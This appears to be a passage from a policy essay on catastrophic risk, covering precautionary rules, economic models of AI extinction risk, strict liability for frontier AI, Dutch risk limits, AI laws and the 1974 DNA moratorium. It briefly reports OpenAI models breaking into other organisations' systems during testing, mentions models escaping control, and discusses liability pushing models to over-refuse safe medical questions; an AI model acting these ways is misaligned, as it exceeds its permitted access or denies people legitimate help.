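Weitzman defends the first assumption by arguing that people have to use limited data to estimate how the climate system behaves. Even if the climate's natural variation follows a bell curve, uncertainty about its width makes the tail of the forecast fatter. More data helps, but no finite amount removes the problem. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to give up almost anything today for a little more security, and cost-benefit analysis cannot produce a meaningful answer.

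The economist William Nordhaus built one of the first models to weigh the costs and benefits of climate policy. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he concedes that Weitzman makes an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but finds that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. The expected loss is finite if the tail is thin enough or if consumption cannot fall below some level above zero. People's behavior also counts against the idea of an infinite loss. Someone who crosses a busy road to buy a newspaper accepts a tiny risk of death for a small benefit, which would make no sense if death were infinitely bad.

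But a finite answer may still be useless. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that consumption falls to its floor, with η again at 2. If the floor is a hundredth of today's consumption, this outcome adds 10 to the expected value of the extra unit. If the floor is a thousandth, it adds 1,000. Nobody can observe where the floor is, so an analyst could make climate policy look a hundred times more or less valuable by changing a number that has no evidence behind it. Weitzman later fell back on this more modest claim, writing that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind the theorem than to its particular mathematics (Weitzman 2011).

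### Precaution reserved for catastrophe

If the probabilities or the size of the loss are too uncertain for a useful calculation, officials need another way to decide, such as a precautionary rule. The philosopher Neil Manson showed in 2002 that these rules all have a damage condition (how bad the threat must be), a knowledge condition (how much evidence there must be) and a remedy. Many disputes about precaution arise because people adjust one of these parts without noticing the others. For example, a rule that requires very little evidence and demands a total ban would forbid almost everything unless its damage condition were very strict.

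The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a prominent critic of strong precaution, which he says creates risks of its own, but he supports a version of it for catastrophic harm. He argues that officials should take the expected cost of a catastrophe seriously even if it is unlikely, and should often pay for a margin of safety beyond that, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance that costs more than the expected loss. He says they should still compare the costs of different precautions.

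The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a stricter rule in 2006, called maximin. Under this rule, people compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general guide to life, maximin is absurd. The economist John Harsanyi imagined someone who must choose between a dull job nearby and an excellent one in a city that can be reached only by plane. Maximin favors the dull job, because the plane might crash. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, most of which come from the philosopher John Rawls:

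- The decision makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Harsanyi's job offer fails the first two conditions, since the chance of a plane crash can be estimated from accident records and the better job matters a great deal. The use of CFCs in spray cans after 1974 fits the conditions much better. Chemists had described a realistic way for the gases to destroy ozone but could not say how likely serious damage was. Losing the ozone layer would have been unacceptable, and a pump or another gas could dispense deodorant almost as well.

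| | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taleb and colleagues | Systemic and irreversible ruin | Safety is not nearly certain | Do not take the action |
| Sunstein | Catastrophe, even if unlikely | Probabilities are low or unclear | Pay for a margin of safety |
| Gardiner | An unacceptable outcome | No reliable probabilities, but a realistic threat | Choose the best worst case |

Gardiner's second condition, that people care little about gains beyond what the cautious option provides, is the hardest to meet for a technology with large benefits. Someone who could expect a cure for cancer, for example, would care about that gain.

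### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Critics of all these rules worry that people could use them to block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Suppose someone warns that a physics experiment has a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending humanity. For the 8 billion people now alive, the expected loss is 0.008 deaths, which at $10 million per life would justify spending $80,000 on prevention. But if the calculation includes 10 million billion people who might live in the future, the expected loss is 10,000 deaths, and the same reasoning would justify spending $100 billion.

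The expected-value rule is therefore vulnerable to this objection too, but treating ruin as infinitely bad makes the problem worse. Taleb and colleagues argue that permanent harm is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. On that view, a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction is exactly as bad as a one-in-two chance, because both give an infinite expected loss. Officials choosing between two options that each carried some risk of extinction would then have no reason to prefer the safer one.

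Taleb and colleagues set aside the risk that an everyday act will end the world. They regard its probability as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of small natural variations. Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic also rules out some risks. Both approaches bring back a rough judgement of probability, since someone has to decide which disasters are too far-fetched to count.

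Comparing a new activity with existing exposures can sometimes settle whether it adds significant risk. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, the risk researcher Seth Baum (2014) discusses radio messages to possible extraterrestrial civilisations, which might in theory attract a hostile one. Baum helped to analyse this danger for a 2013 project and found no significant risk, because the project's transmissions were no stronger than the radio and television signals already leaking into space. The comparison does not cover the much more powerful message that astronomers sent from the Arecibo telescope in 1974. That message was aimed at stars 25,000 light years away, so a reply could not arrive for about 50,000 years.

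### Catastrophe on both sides

A precaution may itself lead to disaster. Manson pointed out that if the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, it may also be enough to forbid the precaution. A treaty to stop global warming, for instance, could conceivably cause an economic depression that ends in nuclear war.

Baum describes a more realistic case, in which governments cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. The particles fall out within about five to ten years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic interrupted the work, temperatures would rise quickly towards the level they would have reached without the particles, and the survivors of one catastrophe would face a second. In the worst case, Baum thinks this could lead to human extinction. But severe warming without the particles could also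 be catastrophic. In some scenarios, much of the world's land would at times be too hot and humid for the human body to survive.

Maximin is little help when using a dangerous technology and forgoing it both have a terrible worst case. Baum compares the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who was poor and seriously ill might accept, because the money could save their life. Whether to use a dangerous technology therefore depends partly on how bad things would be without it. Officials have to compare the two dangers using whatever rough probabilities they have.

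They can also try to remove the cause of a threat instead of adding a new intervention. Taleb and colleagues prefer this because an intervention may have unforeseen side effects. For global warming, this approach favors cutting emissions over spraying particles into the atmosphere. The approach is less useful against a natural pandemic, where there may be no human activity to stop and the best defense may be a new vaccine.

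### Deaths from forgone benefits

Delaying a useful technology can lead to deaths even if the delay causes no catastrophe. Golden rice is a much-debated example. Scientists modified it to supply a building block of vitamin A, because a lack of this vitamin is a serious health problem among the poor. Taleb and colleagues dismiss the related claim that genetically modified crops are needed to prevent famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to get out of poverty. They also note that other remedies exist, such as adding the vitamin to ordinary food. These alternatives matter a good deal, but the comparison with Russian roulette holds only if the crops carry a real risk of ruin, which is disputed.

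Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose a new technology would save a million lives a year, so a five-year delay would result in five million deaths. Extinction would kill 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than one in 1,600. A delay could achieve this fairly easily if the danger is real and the time is used to reduce it. If the delay doesn't reduce the danger, the five million deaths bring no benefit.

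The two losses also differ in kind, since a society that loses five million people can recover and learn from its mistake, which is impossible after extinction. This is a reason to give extinction extra weight, but not to ignore five million deaths.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023) applies this kind of comparison to advanced AI in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asking how large a risk people should accept from AI that would make them much richer but might kill everyone.

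In the simplest version of Jones's model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent and brings a 1 percent chance of extinction. Jones made up these numbers to illustrate the trade-off. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the average person's annual consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing about 6 percent of consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, however, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain. If the chance of extinction is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is about 12 percent from the outset and they should never begin.

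How soon people should stop using AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ (gamma). If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare. It is then best to use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the total chance of extinction has reached one in three. If γ is 2, people should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 percent and a 4 percent total chance of extinction.

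The results differ so much because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2 and life valued as above, an average American's welfare is 6 units a year, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. So if people had no other source of growth, they should accept a risk of at most one in seven to become infinitely rich. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would provide half of that gain anyway, once future benefits are discounted, so the highest acceptable risk is one in fourteen, or about 7 percent.

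Jones also considers the possibility that AI halves the death rate and so raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest one-time extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

| What AI provides | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 percent growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
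| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Longer lives matter so much because their value does not diminish as the value of extra consumption does. A lower death rate and a lower risk of extinction both make people less likely to die, so a gain in one can directly offset a loss in the other. In Gardiner's terms, someone with a high γ may care little about becoming richer than the cautious option allows, but would still care a great deal about living another century.

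Giving more weight to the future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ at 2, the acceptable risk in exchange for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not extend life, because more is at stake. If AI does extend life, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too.

Jones does not offer these figures as a guide to the right level of risk. The model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, which many people who worry about ruin would reject. It also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. People who expect AI to double their life expectancy might accept a 29 percent risk if the only alternative were never having it, but they would have good reason to wait ten years if that cut the risk to 5 percent.

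### How much should people spend on reducing the risk?

In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

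Money may not be able to remove all of the extinction risk. Jones's main example assumes a 1 percent chance of extinction, which would come at the end of ten years. Half of this risk is removable in principle, and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The optimal spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. If the initial risk is 0.5 percent, the optimum is still 8.3 percent.

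Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year, and it was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the main example, for instance, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is only 0.1 percent or if spending is one-fifth as effective.

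Nobody has measured how effectively spending reduces the risk from AI, so the 8.1 percent mostly reflects the ranges that Jones chose. Still, the calculation gives no weight to future generations. With an ordinary, finite value of life and a risk of about 1 percent, cost-benefit analysis can justify spending more than most governments spend on defence. Taleb and colleagues, by contrast, reject such analysis for ruin because they treat the cost of ruin as infinite.

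### Adopting a technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman study how people learn about a danger over time, which neither of Jones's papers covers. In their model, each sector of the economy decides when to switch to a new technology. Productivity grows faster with the new technology than with the old one, but the new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

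In their main example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen starts at 20 percent, and if it is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average. Each year without a disaster lowers that chance, to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40. Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and spread to others as confidence grows. If the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

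In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption of a new technology that raises growth by 1.8 percentage points should take almost 60 years. Faster growth can justify slower adoption because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Slower adoption is justified only if the damage would exceed what the technology produces. If the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

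The decision maker in this model is risk-neutral and maximises expected value. Caution is still worthwhile, because waiting brings information and some mistakes are permanent. A government can therefore have a reason to go slowly without accepting the precautionary principle or treating any loss as infinite. Private firms would go faster than is best for society, because they bear only part of the damage.

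The argument for delay depends on people learning about the danger at the same speed whether or not they use the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the opposite case, in which people discover the harms of AI only by using it, as they did with air bags. People then learn nothing by waiting, and it is generally better to adopt AI faster so that problems come to light sooner.

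Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a compromise in which a regulator first decides whether to allow an AI system's immediate release or require a limited trial, then uses the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. This works if a small trial can reveal the danger and can do only limited harm. Acemoglu and Lensman similarly assume that a disaster damages only the sectors using the technology. Harm from a flawed medical chatbot in one hospital would probably stay limited, but harm from a system that could copy itself to other computers might not.

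## Where do law and regulation already draw the line?

Courts and regulators have had to single out exceptional hazards without an agreed theory of how to weigh the risk of ruin. American judges do so when they decide which activities carry strict liability. Dutch safety officials used a formula that required accidents to be rarer the more people they could kill. More recently, the European Union, California and New York have written definitions for AI based on possible harm, capabilities or the computing power used in training.

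### Why blasters are strictly liable and drivers are not

In most American accident cases, the injured person must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian therefore generally owes nothing. Under strict liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. If a construction company blasts rock with dynamite and a fragment hits a neighbour's house, the company owes compensation even if it took every precaution.

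The special treatment of activities like blasting goes back to an English case, Rylands v. Fletcher. John Rylands built a reservoir, and the water burst through a disused mine shaft and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mines. Rylands had not been negligent, but in 1868 the House of Lords held him liable. The law professor Gerald Boston, in *Strict Liability for Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (1999), traces the American rule to an earlier judgment in the same case, under which people who keep on their land anything "likely to do mischief if it escapes" do so at their own peril.

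American courts often follow the Restatements of Torts, which are summaries of accident law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement has no force in a state until its courts adopt it. Maine's highest court adopted the Restatements' rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities only in 2009, in a family's suit against a blasting company over damage to their property (*Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting, Inc.*, 2009).

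Under the latest version, the Restatement (Third), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. (Teaching notes from Lewis & Clark Law School reproduce the text.) Blasting meets both conditions, but driving fails the second because a large part of the community does it.

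The economic case for strict liability is that negligence law does a poor job of encouraging precautions that victims can't easily prove were needed, and of limiting how much of a dangerous activity people undertake. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might keep the crane, because a victim would struggle to prove that it needed a newer one. Under strict liability, the firm pays for any accident and so has a reason to buy the safer crane. Similarly, a court deciding a negligence claim may consider whether a driver was speeding or drunk, but it won't consider whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians. Drivers who had to pay for every injury would have a reason to consider that danger when deciding whether to drive.

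Shavell therefore accepts the first condition but regards the second as a mistake. Strict liability can apply when one person in a town does something dangerous, but not when hundreds of people do the same thing, even though the danger is then much greater. American courts have at various times treated fireworks, pesticide spraying, dams and the transport of hazardous substances as common. Shavell found no other country that limits strict liability in this way.

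The second condition also fits poorly with the tests for exceptional hazards. Under those tests, car crashes are an ordinary risk because each one does limited damage, not because driving is common. A dam whose failure could destroy a town would still be an exceptional hazard even if every valley had one.

### The six factors

Many courts still use the older Restatement (Second) of 1977. Section 520 tells judges to consider six factors:

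- (a) whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
- (b) how likely it is that the harm will be great
- (c) whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk
- (d) how far the activity is a matter of common usage
- (e) whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens
- (f) how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

Judges are supposed to weigh all six factors in section 520, but Boston read about 100 decisions from 35 years and found that factor (c), whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, nearly always decided the outcome. Plaintiffs rarely won, because judges believed that reasonable care could make almost any activity safe enough. The courts usually asked only whether care could reduce the risk to an acceptable level, rather than eliminate it.

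The outcome depended largely on how broadly a court described the activity. No amount of care prevents harm from a petrol tank that is already leaking, but reasonable care can prevent most leaks. Courts generally described the activity broadly, as "storing petrol in underground tanks", so the claim failed. Judges also disagreed about similar facts. Washington's supreme court found fireworks displays abnormally dangerous, while an Illinois appeals court did not.

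The size of a possible disaster could still be decisive. A Florida court imposed strict liability on a mining company that stored billions of gallons of phosphate slime behind earth dams, mainly because a breach could do enormous damage many miles away. The court added that the dams could break even with the best care.

### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Gabriel Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024) argues that courts should treat the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, like blasting or keeping a tiger, which carry strict liability (liability even when reasonable care was taken). Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026) takes a similar view, using an older term for what the law now calls "abnormally dangerous" activities. The most detailed reply, Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of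 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence as the main basis for holding AI developers liable.

Factors (a) and (b) concern the risk itself. Either a small chance of great harm or a larger chance of lesser harm can satisfy them. Weil's examples of great harm involve a model helping someone build a biological weapon or shut down a city's power grid. Porcaro points to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI models broke into other organisations' systems during testing and the company took nearly a week to realise it, but calls the known loss of data fairly benign. The break-ins are therefore good evidence of a high risk of some harm, but weaker evidence that the harm will be great. Weil believes that the risk of catastrophe is "highly significant" even when developers take reasonable care, but expects this claim to be controversial.

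Under factor (c), Weil argues that reasonable care may not be enough because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. A developer could follow every best practice and still release a dangerous model. Courts tend to describe activities broadly, which would count against this argument. "Developing software" would not satisfy factor (c), because developers can make most software safe by taking care, although "releasing a system whose behavior its makers cannot predict" might satisfy it.

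Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law covers the decision to build or release a model. Weil expects courts to examine only the precautions a developer took, as they do with drivers. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's supreme court, for instance, has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented a model's behavior. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, a defense that strict liability would remove.

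Judges have less need for strict liability if Ramakrishnan is right, but if Weil is right, some victims would have no remedy without it. Boston thinks a court that finds negligence law unable to control a risk should impose strict liability whatever the other factors suggest, because otherwise it would be granting the activity immunity.

### Common use, location and social value

Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly not a common activity, because very few organisations have the computing power it requires. Ramakrishnan expects this to change as more developers, including some outside the United States, produce models with dangerous capabilities. Courts can also treat an activity as common when only one company carries it out, as with a gas company whose pipes run under every street. A judge who looked at the use of AI models rather than their training could easily decide that the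 activity is common.

If twenty companies could each train a model capable of designing a pathogen, the public would be in more danger than if only one could, but the common-usage condition would make the companies less likely to face strict liability. Shavell's objection to that condition is therefore particularly strong for frontier AI.

Location matters for many physical hazards. Maryland's highest court imposed strict liability on a petrol station largely because its underground tank was next to a family's drinking well. But people can use an AI model from anywhere, and the harm may occur on another continent.

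Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, would drop common usage and location from the test for AI. She applies the six factors to a narrower system, a widely used tool that predicts which patients need extra care and that favored white patients over Black ones, and concludes that even this tool may be abnormally dangerous. The tool did serious harm, but it was not an exceptional hazard, because officials could find and correct the bias. The test could therefore cover hazards that are not exceptional.

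Ramakrishnan's case is strongest on factor (f), value to the community. Developers receive only part of the benefit of their models, but under strict liability they would pay for all of the harm. Suppose releasing a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits, of which the developer would earn $2 billion, and cause $3 billion in expected harm. The release would be worthwhile for society, but a developer facing strict liability would expect to lose $1 billion and so would not go ahead.

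The same problem affects which questions a model will answer. A developer liable for every overdose might train its model to refuse questions about safe doses of common medicines, even though the answers help far more people than they hurt. Shavell's general solution is to combine strict liability with subsidies for activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work for AI, because even a heavily subsidised developer would have a reason to block each answer that might lead to a lawsuit.

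Weil responds that liability slows AI development only when the expected harm begins to rival the benefits, which is when developers should be cautious. This argument holds if developers can charge for most of the benefits. The Restatement (Third) leaves social value out of its test, so the dispute doesn't arise there.

Strict liability could instead cover only exceptionally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ordinary medical answers would then stay under negligence law, but someone would have to decide which capabilities qualify as exceptionally dangerous. Ramakrishnan asks where the line would fall among models that can attack critical infrastructure by themselves, find flaws in complex code, or find flaws in simple code. These capabilities differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, which judges already consider in negligence cases. Some dangerous capabilities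 also help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers find them.

### Misuse and harm that is not physical

Another limit of the doctrine could matter more than any of the six factors. Courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous items strictly liable for what buyers do with them. With guns, for example, they regard the misuse as dangerous but not the sale. A developer whose model helped a terrorist make a pathogen could argue that it was in the same position as a gun shop.

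The doctrine also covers only harm to people, land and physical belongings. Porcaro concedes this is a difficulty because many AI incidents involve stolen data or money, but thinks courts might extend the rule to cases where a cyberattack also causes physical harm. This limit would exclude most scams and data breaches, but not the worst possibilities, such as an engineered pandemic, where the harm is physical.

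Weil accepts that calling any software project abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and that judges who applied the current rules mechanically would probably not do so. Some obstacles, such as common usage and the rule about sellers, would remain even if everyone agreed that a model could kill millions. Legislators could remove these obstacles by naming particular capabilities in a statute.

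### Damages that no company could pay

Even a clear strict liability rule would not make a developer pay for a large enough catastrophe. In Daniel Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil estimated that insurance policies cover at most about $10 billion. At $10 million per life, this would cover about 1,000 deaths. A company facing claims for a million deaths would go bankrupt, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

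Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would work better in such cases. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but has the same chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, which would save it from bankruptcy. This works only if juries can recognise adequate care in a field where experts disagree about what it is.

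Weil would instead make developers pay for near misses. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss, to reflect the disaster that might have happened. Weil's example is a system with one chance in 10,000 of causing a million deaths and one chance in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to 8,000. At $10 million per life, the total is $81 billion.

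Almost all of that sum comes from the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can measure. Weil replies that juries need only be right on average, because a developer deciding whether to take a risk will respond to the damages it expects to pay. Current law is another obstacle, since it allows punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and the US Constitution limits their size.

The method also requires many near misses for every catastrophe. With 1,000 of them and a limit of $10 billion per case, courts could in principle charge developers for a disaster costing $10 trillion, or a million lives. With only ten, they could charge for no more than $100 billion, or 10,000 lives. Weil accepts that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release.

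Nuclear power offers another model. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making frontier developers strictly liable for defined "Critical AI Occurrences", but only up to a cap, so that insurers can cover the liability. Weil objects that although a cap helps to compensate victims, it does little to prevent the largest disasters, because a developer would pay the same amount for any catastrophe whose damages exceed it.

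Ramakrishnan notes that liability gives AI developers a reason not to investigate their models' risks, because doing so creates evidence that victims can use in court. Although he defends negligence law, he concludes that AI urgently needs rules that apply before harm occurs.

### The Dutch limit on large accidents

Dutch regulators developed such a rule for industrial sites. They first used it for filling stations that sold liquefied petroleum gas, which can explode, and later extended it to other sites with large amounts of dangerous substances. The formula is F(N) = 10^−3/N^2, where F(N) is the highest acceptable chance per year that an accident at one site kills N or more people.

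For ten deaths, N^2 is 100, so the limit is 10^−5, or one in 100,000 a year. The table compares this limit with a proportionate rule, under which an accident that kills ten times as many people need only be ten times rarer.

| Deaths (at least) | Dutch limit per site per year | Proportionate limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |

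The Dutch limit requires a hundredfold reduction in probability for each tenfold increase in deaths. A proportionate limit, with an exponent of 1 instead of 2, would require only a tenfold reduction. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the Dutch limit is therefore 100 times stricter than the proportionate one. In effect, regulators treated an accident with 100 deaths as 100 times as bad as one with ten, although it kills only ten times as many people. The choice of exponent, which determines how much extra weight large accidents receive, was a value judgement.

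The Netherlands also had a limit for individuals. Nobody could build houses or schools where a person who stayed there permanently and without protection would have more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an accident at the hazardous site. That limit was the same whether ten people lived nearby or 10,000, while the societal limit depended on how many people a single accident could kill.

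Unlike the individual limit, the societal limit was only a guideline. Local authorities had to consider it, but they could approve a site that exceeded it if they thought the benefits were large enough. The guideline also applied to each site separately. If 1,000 sites were each at the limit for ten deaths, the country could expect one such accident every 100 years.

The formula becomes hard to use for much larger disasters. For a million deaths, the limit would be one in a million billion a year. No accident record or realistic test could confirm a figure that low. A filling station can still meet it, because its tank doesn't hold enough gas to kill a million people. The developer of a self-spreading pathogen or a highly capable AI system would need a comparable reason why the harm had to stay small, and could not rely on an estimate that a disaster was unlikely.

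### How AI laws define catastrophe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, turns the definition into three essential characteristics and adds six contributing ones. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead set numerical thresholds for deaths and damage.

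| Rule | Threshold | What it measures | What it misses | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU definition of systemic risk | A risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and can spread at scale | The model's capabilities and the breadth of possible harm | How many deaths or how much damage; probability | Capability and possible harm |
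| Code of Practice, three essential characteristics | The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the value chain | Whether a risk fits the Act's definition | The same as the definition | Capability and possible harm |
| Code of Practice, six contributing characteristics | The risk grows with capability, grows with reach, develops fast, sets off other risks, is hard to reverse, or can come from a few actors or events | How difficult the harm would be to contain or correct | How to weigh the six, or how much of each is enough | Capability, reach and type of harm |
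| EU computing presumption | More than 10^25 operations in training | Computing power | Better training methods; computing power used after training | Computing power |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Size of a possible incident | Gradual harm; the difference between 51 deaths and extinction | Possible harm, for models above 10^26 operations |
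| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same figures as SB 53 | Size of a possible incident | The same as SB 53 | Possible harm, for models above 10^26 operations |

The six contributing characteristics come closest to the criteria for exceptional hazards. They include irreversibility, which is also one of the WBGU's criteria, and cascading effects, which Perrow feared in complex, tightly coupled systems. They also include speed and the ability of a few people to cause great harm, both of which the WBGU left out. But no single one of the six is required. Under the Code, companies must also always assess four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

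The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to those of the most advanced models. Suppose today's best model can help a novice make a pathogen. If much better models appear next year, the older one may no longer match the most advanced, but it will be just as useful to the novice.

A computing threshold avoids this problem because it stays fixed until someone changes it. The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach this total in about 29 days. Developers can calculate the total before training begins, but they can measure a model's capabilities only once it exists, and its harm only after people have used it.

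But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods can produce the same capabilities with fewer operations, and a model can become more capable after training if it spends longer on each problem. A very large model could also be harmless. The EU therefore allows developers to argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate models below it as posing one. The threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would fall under the EU's presumption but not under either state law. The heaviest duties in both states also apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

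SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to an incident above the law's thresholds in one of three ways: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. New York's legislature first set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amendments brought the state's law into line with California's. Because the definition covers harm that might happen, a company's duties begin before any such incident occurs.

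Both laws count only harm from a single incident. If a chatbot contributed to 1,000 suicides over a year, each would be a separate incident, and the total would not count as a catastrophe. These deaths are more like those from early air bags than those from a pandemic, because people can notice the pattern and change the product.

The laws also put very different disasters in the same category. An incident with 51 deaths is comparable to a bad coach or ferry accident, and society would recover from it. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, the death of 15 percent of the world's population, is more than 20 million times higher. The laws also don't specify how likely an incident must be for the risk to count as "material". By comparison, the Dutch formula would allow a one in 2.5 million chance per year of an accident with 50 deaths.

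A low threshold makes sense for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Complying costs a large developer little, so a false alarm does limited harm. A law that let officials block a model, as some bills in Congress would, could delay a useful technology for years. It would need a higher threshold, one that excludes disasters on the scale of a ferry accident and covers only threats to civilisation.

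## What happened when biologists restricted their own research before any harm?

In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop doing certain experiments in genetic engineering. No law required it, and the experiments had not hurt anyone. Scientists complied, and by 1976 the US government had turned the request into detailed rules. Researchers and officials have since tried to restrict in advance both research that makes pathogens more dangerous and the creation of "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life.

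### The letter and the moratorium

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was learning to join DNA from different species to make what biologists call recombinant DNA. Some of the DNA came from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. The biologist Robert Pollack worried that this DNA might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories and the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg had not planned to put the DNA into bacteria. He held off anyway, because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

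By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had put genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and the genes worked. Worried colleagues took the matter to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice. His committee replied with an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974).

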